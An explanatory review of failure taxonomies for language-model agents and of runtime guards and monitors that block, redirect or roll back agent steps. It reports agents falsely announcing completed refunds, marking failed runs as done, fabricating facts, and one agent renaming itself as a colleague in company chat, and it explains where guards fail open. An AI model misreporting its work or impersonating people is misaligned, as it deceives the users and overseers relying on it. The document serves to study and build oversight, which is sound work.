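# Failure categories and runtime guards for language-model agents with fixed weights

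## How a fixed model works as an agent and where a guard can act

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task in several steps, such as repairing code, changing a hotel booking or paying a refund. The model only turns text into text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the commands, keeps the record and ends the run. Agents still fail at many of these tasks, and the failures tend to recur in recognisable forms, such as reporting a refund that never went through or deleting the file the agent was supposed to repair. The model's weights are usually fixed, so a failed run does not change the model, and nothing in it makes the same failure less likely next time.

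Researchers read recorded runs and sort the failures into named categories, called failure modes. A taxonomy is a set of failure modes defined precisely enough for different people to apply them the same way. Engineers write runtime guards, which are checks outside the model that run during a task and can block a step, add an instruction, return the run to an earlier point or call in a person. It is still unclear how well these categories work as a basis for guards, and how much less often the failures occur once the guards are in place. Much of the evidence comes from 2026 preprints, some of them written by people who sell guard software.

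### The loop

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a function from a context *c* to an output *y*, written *y = LM(c)*. The context is all the text (or images) that the model receives for one call. An agent wraps one or more of these calls in interaction with the outside world, and the harness settles what goes into the context, which tools are available, where the program stores its state and when the run may stop. In most agents the cycle looks like this:

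1. The harness builds the context from standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the task and the record of the run so far.
2. The model produces text, which may contain a tool call: the name of a tool with its arguments.
3. The harness runs the call. The model never touches the database or the file system; it only writes a request.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and goes back to the first step.
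5. When the model's text contains no tool call, the harness ends the run and treats that text as the final report.

The same few lines of control flow drive coding agents and, according to *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), robots. A run ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the task is done.

A trajectory is the ordered record of one run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ and so on, where C₁ is the opening context, each G is a piece of model output, each R is the environment's response and ⊕ joins them end to end. This notation fits a harness that only appends to the context. Other harnesses also shorten the context during the run. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for example, checks whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold for compaction. Compaction may remove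 a correction given early in a long run from the context.

### What "frozen" means

Weights are the numbers set during training, and a frozen agent starts every run with the same ones. The model cannot "remember yesterday's session", as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) puts it. If a user corrects the agent on Monday, the correction works that day because it is in the context, but it is gone on Tuesday unless the harness puts the text back or an engineer has turned it into code. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam*, for example, loads a store of memories into its opening instructions. Text in the context works only if the model's output follows it, while code in the harness runs regardless.

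Frozen weights do not make a frozen agent. Developers update harnesses much faster than they retrain models, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update can change the tools, the handling of context or the way the loop ends while the model stays the same. There's also a plainer difficulty, which is that outsiders often can't check that the weights stayed put. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, a study of guards on coding agents, reached their models through a provider's service and knew them only by the name of the route. They assumed that nothing material changed behind it and say that they could not verify this. (Both founded Failproof AI, the company that develops the guard software they tested.)

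### One task and four places to intervene

An invented example is an agent that handles returns for a bookshop. It has three tools: `get_order`, `refund` and `send_email`. Its task is: "The atlas in order 318 arrived damaged. Refund it and email the customer."

The model calls `get_order` and receives two items, an atlas at €40 and a novel at €15. It then calls `refund` for €55, the price of the whole order. The payment service returns an error and no money moves. The model calls `send_email` to say that the refund is on its way, and finishes with "Refund issued, customer informed." The model therefore requested the wrong amount and then treated the failed call as successful.

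Software can step in when the task arrives, before a tool call, after its result, and when the agent tries to stop. The table shows what each guard action would do in the bookshop.

| Moment | Denial | Instruction | Rollback | Escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task arrives | No call to deny yet; the harness can refuse the task | Add "refund only the damaged item" | Nothing to undo, but the harness can save a copy of the order database | Pass the request to a clerk |
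| Before the €55 refund runs | Block the call, because €55 exceeds the price of the atlas | Add "the atlas cost €40" | Discard the proposed call and have the model produce the step again | Hold the call until a clerk approves it |
| After the error comes back | Too late | Add "the refund failed and no money has moved" | Restore the context and the database to the point before the refund | Send the error and the trajectory to a clerk |
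| Agent tries to stop | No call to deny; the harness can refuse to end the run | Add "order 318 has no refund" and start another turn | Return to the point before the refund, although the email has gone out | Leave the case open for a clerk |

Harnesses in daily use already expose these moments. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they are called `UserPromptSubmit`, `PreToolUse`, `PostToolUse` and `Stop`. Users can attach a small program, called a hook, to each event, and the harness runs it whenever that event occurs.

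When a task arrives, a guard has only the task description, so this stage is mostly useful for deciding which guards apply. Agarwal and Jain decide this by matching phrases in the description. If it mentions a server that must stay reachable, they turn on the guard for servers.

A guard can deny a tool call outright only before it runs, which is also the last chance to prevent an irreversible action. Hooks in *Orchestral AI* (2026) can approve, reject or modify the call, and one of them sorts commands into safe, unsafe and needing a person's approval. *MANTA* (2026) describes a guard that detects an identical repeated call and returns the earlier result instead of running it again. Adding an instruction at this point does not stop the call. In Claude Code, the model reads added text on its next request, so if a guard attached a note to the €55 refund without denying it, the model would read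 the note after the refund had run.

Once the result is back, the guard can only affect what the model does about it. The bookshop error is common. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents on 507 simulated business tasks and labelled each failed run by its dominant symptom. On average across 14 models, 79.9% of failures involved a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent did not recover from. Some of those agents carried on as though the step had worked. The labelling rule inflates the figure somewhat because this symptom is checked first, so any run that shows it gets the label, whatever else went wrong.

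A harness can roll back a database it controls, but it can't unsend an email. If it restores only the context to an earlier state, the model loses the record of a change that is still in effect, which may be worse than not intervening.

When the model declares that it has finished, a guard can check the agent's report against the facts. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) gives the most weight to the hook that runs at this point. Any text the hook returns becomes a new turn, so a guard without a limit could send the agent back to work forever. Agarwal and Jain cap the number of nudges for this reason.

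Guards can also cause problems or fail to run. Anthropic advises users to phrase added text as plain fact, because wording that resembles a system command can trigger the model's defences against injected instructions, and the model then reports the text to the user instead of acting on it. Several reasonable guards can together take up too much of the context; *Research-Native by Construction* allows at most one injected message per turn. By default, a Claude Code hook that crashes or points to a missing file usually lets the action go ahead. Users can set hooks to block the action instead, but this setting doesn't affect hooks that run when the agent stops. A study that reports only that a guard was installed therefore leaves it unclear whether the guard worked.

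### Three causes of the same failure

Suppose the bookshop agent keeps refunding the wrong amount. The model may be unable to work out partial refunds, in which case blocking the call just leads to another wrong call. Or it may usually get the amount right but sometimes use the order total, and a well-timed check may then be enough. Or `get_order` may return only the total, so that no model could work out the price of the atlas. In that case the tool needs fixing, and a guard that keeps reminding the model about amounts would hide the fault.

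Runtime guards can mainly be expected to help with unreliability, and Agarwal and Jain select their cases accordingly. They exclude failures caused by missing competence or by faults in the provider or the final test. They keep a failure only if there is evidence that the agent can solve the task (such as success on a paired attempt or a working intermediate product), if an observable state precedes the failure, and if a limited intervention could change the outcome without supplying the solution. Requiring an observable state makes it possible to write a rule later.

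Repeated attempts help to distinguish tasks a model can't do from tasks it does unreliably. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time, failed 106 every time, and had mixed results on the other 160. Kimi-K3, a model with openly available weights, passed 68 every time, failed 31 every time, and had mixed results on 408. Kimi-K3 therefore solved more tasks at least once than Claude Opus 5 did, and a guard could help it on far more tasks, if guards can turn occasional success into regular success.

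Even 20 failures don't show that a model can't do a task. A model with a 10% chance of passing will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Some of the tasks a model never passes may also have a broken tool or a faulty test.

### Verifiers, pass@k and pass^k

The verifier checks after a run whether the task was done. Li and colleagues compare the final state of the database with what the task required, and a run passes only if every check holds, so either a missing refund or an extra one makes it fail. The agent's own report is a poor substitute, since 84.86% of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models ended cleanly, with a final message that marked the task as done and contained no question.

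When an agent attempts each task more than once, researchers report two numbers besides the average success rate, pass@1. The older one, pass@k, is the share of tasks solved in at least one of *k* attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the share solved in all *k*. For ten tasks tried twice, the results might be:

| Tasks | First attempt | Second attempt |
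| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | pass | pass |
| 2 | fail | pass |
| 1 | pass | fail |
| 2 | fail | fail |

The agent passed 13 of 20 attempts, so pass@1 is 65%. It solved eight tasks at least once, so pass@2 is 80%. It solved five both times, so pass^2 is 50%. Someone who can easily check the answers and retry may care about pass@2. A high pass^2 is better for a customer who requests one refund now and another next month, when the agent gets only one attempt at each.

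With more than *k* attempts per task, there is a better estimate than looking at the first *k*. If a task has *n* attempts and *c* successes, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This just counts combinations. Ten attempts with four successes contain 45 possible pairs; 15 of them are two failures and 6 are two successes, which gives a pass@2 of 67% and a pass^2 of 13% for that task.

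The gap can be large on real benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a mid-sized coding model, DeepSWE-preview, ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. Its pass@1 was 34.4%, its pass@5 52.9% and its pass^5 15.5%.

### Why one success after a correction proves little

A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or fragment of one) that could come next, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Each token and each tool result becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow, so one different token near the start can lead to a different file, command and plan. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs token by token and found that the runs often diverge within the first few percent of the text.

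Results still vary at temperature zero, the setting that should make a model always pick the most likely token, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way a server groups requests affect the output. Another of their models, Qwen3-32B, scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs of the same benchmark at temperature zero with identical settings. The three models they tested are smaller than the strongest current ones, but stronger models also vary. When Agarwal and Jain tested three tiers of GPT-5.6 without any guard, between 16 and 19 of 87 tasks passed in exactly one of two identical attempts.

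Suppose an engineer finds four failures in the first attempt at the ten tasks, writes a correction and reruns those four. Two pass, but the same two also pass in the second column of the table, which is an ordinary second attempt with no correction, so the reruns don't show that the correction helped. The engineer would also miss the task that passed first and failed second, because only the failures were rerun. Telling a real repair from a lucky one takes a comparison run that retries without the correction, known as a resampling control, and enough attempts to make luck an unlikely explanation. On a task with even odds of passing, a useless correction will still be followed by three successes in a row one time in eight.

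## Failure categories drawn from recorded runs

To stop the bookshop agent from announcing refunds that never went through, an engineer needs to know how often this happens and needs a description of the failure that also fits new cases. Both come from reading trajectories. The best-known failure taxonomy built this way is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, derived it from runs of systems in which several agents share a task. Most later schemes either build on MAST or are defined in contrast to it.

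### From notes on runs to named modes

Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, a research method that derives categories from the material instead of a list written beforehand. In the first step, open coding, an annotator reads a run and writes a short note wherever something goes wrong. For the bookshop run, the notes might be "refunded both items, only one damaged" and "told customer about refund after payment error". The annotator compares each new note with the earlier ones. A note that a hotel agent confirmed a booking the server had rejected probably describes the same failure as the second bookshop note, so the annotator merges the two under one name. If a name covers two different behaviours, the annotator splits it. The work stops when further runs produce no new categories.

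Six experts examined 150 recorded runs from five frameworks (software packages for building teams of agents). The runs covered programming and mathematics and averaged more than 15,000 lines of text. Each expert spent over 20 hours on the work.

Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the definitions the same way. In each round, all three independently labelled the same five new runs, discussed their disagreements and revised the list by rewording, adding, merging or deleting modes. After three rounds and 15 runs, they had 14 modes.

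The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of decisions on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same number of labels at random. Suppose each annotator marks 10 of 100 runs as ending too early, but only five of those runs are the same. They agree on 90 runs (5 with the mark and 85 without). They would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% by chance, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. The correction matters a lot here because most failure modes are rare, and two people who rarely mark anything will agree almost all the time.

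The three annotators reached an average kappa of 0.88 in the final rounds. By then they had spent about ten hours arguing over the definitions, so this is good evidence that people who have worked out a shared reading can apply the list, and weaker evidence about a newcomer who has only the written text. A further round on two systems that had played no part in the development, OpenManus and Magentic-One, gave 0.79. (The paper's introduction words this as though it were the score of the labelling model, but the methods section gives it as agreement between people.)

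Labelling all 1,642 runs from seven frameworks by hand was impractical, so a language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled them. Its prompt contained the run, the definitions and a few examples that people had labelled. Without the examples, o1 matched the human labels in 89% of decisions, but kappa was only 0.58. With them, agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.77. o1 still missed 23% of the labels that people had assigned, and about one in six of the labels it assigned were ones that people had not. These error rates are rough because the test runs came from the agreement studies, which covered only 21 runs.

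### The fourteen modes and their authors' repairs

| Group | Mode | What goes wrong | Share of labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent exchanges drop out and the run falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
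| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents carry on because none recognises when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue starts again for no good reason | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The run drifts away from its task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something that another agent needs | 0.8% |
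| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not fit its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or only part of it | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result and passes something wrong | 9.1% |

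A run can carry several labels, and the shares add up to 100%, so each is a share of all labels rather than of runs.

An example of information withholding comes from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the username was a phone number, but it reported only that the login had failed and asked for the correct credentials. More logins then failed. As an example of missing verification, the paper describes a chess program written by ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company. The program passed superficial checks, such as whether it compiled, but the agents had not tested whether it followed the rules of chess.

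The frequencies are a poor guide to any other system. ChatDev, MetaGPT (another imitation software company) and AG2 (which worked on mathematics and general-knowledge questions) supplied 1,357 of the 1,642 runs. They used the GPT-4 family, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two smaller open models. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The common failures also differ between systems in the collection. AppWorld's agents often stopped too early, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups and 1.56 times as many in the third. To decide which guard to write first, engineers will have to count failures in their own runs.

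Cemri and colleagues also used the list to repair ChatDev, where one agent was ending conversations without the consent of the agent playing the chief executive, a case of disobeying the role specification. Giving the chief executive the final say over ending conversations raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a step that checked the program against the overall aim of the task raised it by 15.6%. The model stayed the same, so the categories led to useful changes outside it. But the paper's main text gives each gain as a single figure with no resampling control, and completion rates remained low. Both repairs also changed how every run worked, whereas a guard acts only when it detects a sign of the failure. The new check does, however, sit where a guard on stopping would.

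### Other ways to sort the same failures

MAST sorts failures mainly by the part of the team that broke down. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes two alternatives, sorting by the stage of the run or by the path from cause to symptom. Some schemes choose their categories to help with diagnosis or repair.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into ten modes across three dimensions that follow the agent's loop. The reasoning modes are wrong context, insufficient context, overlooked context and departures from instructions. The control-flow modes are stopping too early, running too long and looping. The action modes are a tool call that contradicts the preceding reasoning, a malformed call, and a call that fails while running. Separating insufficient from overlooked context helps anyone writing a guard, because a guard can point to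 a price that the model overlooked but not to one that `get_order` never returned.

The diagnostic program AgentScope turns each failure mode into a condition that a correct run should satisfy. To find mismatches between reasoning and action, it uses a language model to judge whether the action at step *t* fits the purpose of step *t* − 1. AgentScope collects all the violations and then picks the one that best explains the bad outcome. AgentRx, another diagnostic tool, also checks constraints step by step after a run is over. These checks can be slow. AgentScope needed about 750 seconds and 242 model calls for a run of 120 steps.

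In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end, the phase in which it arose, the kind of state it corrupted and the controls that might have caught it. One of their examples is an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and then waited for 81 turns. They recorded the earliest fault because labelling a failure like this one as waiting would miss the decision that caused it. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the faults, and fabrications for 26%. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and the study has no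 measure of its agreement with human annotators.

AdaMAST (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026, *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*), by several of MAST's authors, sorts failures by what would need to change to fix them. A failure is system-level if the fix is to change the harness, role-specific if the fix is to change what one agent in the team does, and domain-specific if the agent needs knowledge about the task.

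The bookshop run contains two errors, and the schemes would probably label them as follows.

| Scheme | €55 refund for a €40 atlas | Email sent despite the payment error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAST | Disobeying the task specification | No or incomplete verification |
| Bi and colleagues | Departure from instructions | Overlooked context |
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong decision | Dropped observation |
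| AdaMAST | Domain-specific: supply the refund rule | System-level: compare the report with the payment record |

The MAST label for the email does not identify what the agent should have checked. "Dropped observation" is more specific because it means the error message was in the model's input, where a guard could also find it.

### A list for each system

AdaMAST also differs from MAST in that language models write its categories. They read the runs of one particular system, propose failure modes, merge duplicates and drop any for which the runs contain no evidence. Four model annotators, with no human labelers, then label five held-out runs per round. If their average pairwise kappa on broad failure areas is below 0.75, the program edits the list and starts another round, up to a maximum of five.

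Cemri and colleagues accept that their agreement test measures only consistency, since four copies of a model could agree perfectly on a bad list of categories. They therefore compared the labels with those of human experts on TRAIL, a public set of annotated agent runs. Annotators using the AdaMAST categories reached a kappa of 0.682 with the experts, compared with 0.516 for annotators using TRAIL's own hand-written categories.

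The argument for a separate list is that general ones miss failures specific to a particular job. For example, a general list is unlikely to include a programming agent committing to a greedy strategy on a problem that needs dynamic programming. Lists for six domains had an average overlap of only 0.14 (the number of modes in both lists divided by the number in either). Fixed lists can also contain modes that don't apply. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds no counterpart to three MAST modes (step repetition, lost history and conversation reset) in its taxonomy for teams whose members each hold their own context.

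Still, most of the benefit seems to come from having any list of failure categories. In one test, the coding agent SWE-agent worked on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repairs. It solved 60% when it reflected on its failures in free text, 68% with the MAST list and 70% with AdaMAST, a difference of one task between the two lists. In some other runtime settings, the fixed MAST list did as well as AdaMAST.

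AdaMAST had a clearer advantage in choosing between finished attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a judge used AdaMAST's categories to pick one of five attempts. This scored 8 to 15 points higher than a single attempt. On the two harnesses that still had room to improve, it also scored 3.4 to 4.5 points higher than the same method with MAST's categories. Dividing the categories by place of repair has not shown a clear benefit of its own. An undivided list scored 3.3 points lower on one benchmark and 1.7 points lower on another, but neither difference was statistically conclusive.

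During a run, AdaMAST adds its list of failure categories to the agent's context and instructs the agent to compare its recent steps with the list at certain checkpoints. If the agent finds a match, it gets up to three attempts at a repair and must then report what is still wrong. Claude Code solved 70.7% of tasks with this addition and 64.0% without it. Because the agent judges its own work, the method depends on the same model that made a mistake to recognize it.

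### Which labels separate failed runs from good ones

A failure mode that is common in failed runs is still useless as an alarm if it is just as common in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from IBM Research, applies MAST labels to both failed and successful runs of agents that diagnose faults in cloud computer systems. The agents had to work out from alerts, logs and configuration changes which component had caused an incident. The last column below divides the first percentage by the second.

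| Model | Label | Failed runs with the label | Successful runs with the label | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Incorrect verification | 66% | 14% | 4.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | Incorrect verification | 83% | 43% | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Incorrect verification | 94% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Step repetition | 71% | 59% | 1.2 |

Repetition appears in more of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than incorrect verification does (71% against 66%), which would favour writing the repetition guard first, but that guard would also interrupt more successful runs. If the agent made 400 attempts, of which 300 would succeed, a guard that interrupts every run with a repeated step would interrupt 71 of the 100 bad runs and 177 of the 300 good ones, so about 71% of its interruptions would be unnecessary. A guard that could recognise incorrect verification would interrupt 66 bad runs and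 42 good ones, so 39% of its interruptions would be unnecessary.

Multiplying the odds of failure by the ratio gives the same result. Before any label, the odds in this example are 1 to 3. A ratio of 1.2 raises them to 0.4 to 1, or a 29% chance of failure, barely above the 25% for all runs. A ratio of 4.7 raises the chance to 61%. The harm from unnecessary interruptions depends on the action taken. Ending a run because of a repeated step could discard a good result, while returning the stored answer to an identical call, as in MANTA, does very little harm.

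These numbers call for some caution because Jha and colleagues don't report how many runs the percentages are based on, so their precision is unknown. The best ratio also comes from only one model. For the other two, the label appeared in almost half of the successful runs.

A more basic problem is that "incorrect verification" partly restates the outcome. If an agent checks its diagnosis, accepts it and turns out to be wrong, an annotator who sees the whole run has good reason to apply the label. A guard has to decide before anyone knows the right answer. It can check whether the agent ran a verification step and what the result was, but it can't detect that the verification was incorrect without an independent source of truth. So the 4.7 describes how well the label separates runs after they end, and is probably an upper limit for a guard that tries to detect the same error during a run.

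Repetition is easy to detect, but the label covers too much. The paper suggests that some repetition is a natural part of exploring, but it also reports that most repeated tool calls were failed calls that the agent retried without correcting, and that none of the re-analysis was productive. Both could be true if many agents waste a few calls and still reach the right diagnosis. A narrower rule, such as interrupting only after several identical calls with the same error, might separate bad runs from good ones better than the broad label does. To find out, the engineer would have to count how often the rule is triggered in both.

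Because of their results, Jha and colleagues moved control of the run out of the model. In their system, EoG, ordinary code chooses which component to examine next, keeps the record and ends the investigation, while the model judges one component at a time. With GPT-5.1, recall of the root causes, scored over the majority of three runs, rose from 11.4% to 88.6% on 35 incidents. When they instead described the same procedure in the prompt and left the model to carry it out, recall was 2.9%. But EoG also follows a map of how the components depend on one another, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing any single MAST mode.

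### Symptoms, origins and the decisive step

Even a label with a good ratio may not identify the cause. Wang and colleagues added MAST labels to their 95 runs and compared them with the faults they had traced. Each of the ten common labels covered between 4 and 11 origins (combinations of phase and corrupted state). "Incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs, of which 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a garbled handover between agents, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective brief. A second check of the agent's work could miss the garbled handovers, because the agent may have solved the wrong problem correctly. To catch the fabrications, a guard would have to check where a fact came from.

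The faults usually began early in a run, which leaves time to intervene. In the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection that Zhang, Yin and colleagues released in 2025, the median fault began 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after another 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the 95 failed runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms at those distances as verified.

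An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state. Typically the agent made a new plan but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in a different form. Telling the agent "you are repeating yourself" might well have the same result. The annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to test this.

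Finding the step at which to intervene is harder than naming the failure. Who&When contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Bi and colleagues tested three models on finding that step, using their own program and two plain prompting methods, one in which the model reads the whole run at once and one in which it goes through the run step by step. The table gives the share of runs in which the model identified the exact step without having seen the solution to the task.

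| Model | Method | Short, automatically generated teams | Long, hand-built team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Whole run at once | 16.7% | 5.2% |
| | Step by step | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| | AgentScope | 28.6% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Whole run at once | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| | Step by step | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| | AgentScope | 25.4% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Whole run at once | 27.0% | 3.6% |
| | Step by step | 34.1% | 15.5% |
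| | AgentScope | 36.5% | 25.9% |

The best result on the short runs was 38.1% with the solution supplied. AgentScope helps GPT-4o a good deal, but step-by-step prompting does about as well with GPT-5.1. Scores reach 79% when an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct, but the short runs have a median of about ten steps, so this seven-step window covers most of a typical run.

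Bi and colleagues also built a test set by inserting failures into 303 successful runs. AgentScope identified the exact step of the failure in 28–35% of them, compared with 1–18% for plain prompting. With GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, AgentScope included the right category among its answers in 42–46% of runs. The inserted failures followed the same ten modes that AgentScope checks for, so the test was probably easier for it than one based on failures from real use would be.

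Part of the difficulty is that a run may have no single right step to mark. Wang and colleagues describe the decisive step in Who&When as the one whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Bi and colleagues say the collection generally marks the first mistake, which can be a different step. Wang's team placed the origin of the failure before the marked step in 37 of 88 runs, usually because an earlier plan already contained the wrong assumption that the marked step acted on.

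Human annotators also disagree about where a run failed. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators marked failed runs independently, and their first-round agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that experts often chose different steps, and that a model's answers varied in much the same way when it was asked several times. The paper therefore scores models against several human judgements at once.

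Some failures happen outside the agents' steps. Wang and colleagues searched the raw text of all 184 Who&When runs and found that in 26 of the 58 long ones, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25, usually the web-browsing agent. A guard based on their labels would usually monitor that agent, although the failure happened in the harness.

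## Turning a failure category into a rule that software can enforce

A label such as "no or incomplete verification" describes a finished run, but a guard has to act during the run, using only the task, the steps so far and the step the model has just proposed. Some failure categories can be translated directly into a condition on those steps, some have to be reworded first, and some can't be translated at all. Security researchers worked out much of what separates these cases before language-model agents existed, while studying software that monitors other software.

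### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. The monitor has no information about the program's later steps or about other possible runs, and this restricts the rules it can enforce:

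1. The monitor judges one run at a time, so each run on its own must either keep the rule or break it.
2. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put it right. The rule has to treat a violation as final.
3. The monitor must act after a finite number of steps, so a run that breaks the rule must already have broken it at some definite step.

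Rules that meet all of these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), give definitions that amount to the following, where σ and τ are runs and P is the rule:

- **Safety:** if σ breaks P, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that every run starting with σ′ breaks P.
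- **Liveness:** every finite σ is the beginning of some τ that satisfies P.

In the bookshop, "never refund more than the price of the damaged item" is a safety property. Once the agent has sent the €55, no later step can undo the violation. "The customer eventually gets the refund" is a liveness property. However many steps the agent has wasted, it could still issue the refund at the next one, so the monitor can never determine that the rule has been broken. Halting the agent would prevent the refund.

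Schneider has a similar example, in which a customer pays and the seller must then provide a service. A monitor can block any other action the seller tries after the payment, but it can't make the seller act. This limit matters a lot for agents because they can end their own runs.

Adding a deadline can make a requirement enforceable if the deadline is counted in program steps. A monitor can enforce "Release the file within ten steps of opening it" by halting the program before an eleventh step. "Release it within ten seconds" is also a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the program halts. Similarly, a harness can limit the number of tool calls an agent makes before running a test, but it can't ensure that a refund arrives within an hour.

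### Rewording "the agent forgot to verify"

Forgetting to verify is an omission, so the obvious rule against it ("the agent eventually runs a check") is a liveness property. An engineer can turn it into a safety property by rewording it as "the agent may not stop before a check has run". A violation is then a bad event, stopping without a check, that happens at a definite step.

Temporal logic has a compact notation for such rules. ◇*p* means that *p* holds now or at some later step, □*p* means that *p* holds at every step from now on, and ¬*p* means that *p* does not hold. *p* W *q* ("*p* weak-until *q*") means that *p* holds at every step until *q* holds, or forever if *q* never holds.

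| Failure | Rule as a demand that something happen | Rule as a condition on another step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent finishes without testing | ◇check | ¬stop W check |
| The agent edits the code again after its last test | □(edit → ◇check) | □(edit → (¬stop W check)) |
| The agent tells the customer about a refund that failed | ◇refund | ¬announce W refund |

The middle row suits most programming agents, because the top row would allow any number of untested edits after an early test.

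Here "stop" has to mean that the harness accepts the agent's final report. A monitor that can only halt the run would keep an unchecked report from going out as finished work, but the run would still end without a check. A harness can refuse the report and give the model another turn, which makes the reworded rule much more useful.

The reworded rule is still weaker than the original. An agent that loops forever satisfies ¬stop W check, and so does one cut off by a time limit. The engineer also has to define "check". If any test command counts, an agent can satisfy the rule with a test as superficial as ChatDev's check that its chess program compiled. If the test has to pass, an agent that can't fix the bug can never finish, so the rule needs some way to let it stop.

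### Monitors that can insert or withhold actions

Many guards do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, compared four kinds of monitor, which they model as abstract machines:

- A truncation automaton can only halt the program.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions.
- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own.
- An edit automaton can do all of these.

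They require every monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. A guard that misses a violation is therefore unsound, and one that blocks correct work is not transparent.

One of their examples is a cable-car passenger who must show a ticket either before or after boarding. If she boards without showing it, an insertion automaton can add the action of showing it to the driver. If she was going to show it anyway, showing it twice does no harm. A harness can handle forgotten tests in the same way, by running the test suite itself when the agent tries to stop, because repeating a test is usually harmless. A guard that inserted a missing refund would be much riskier, because the agent might also issue the refund later and the customer would be refunded twice.

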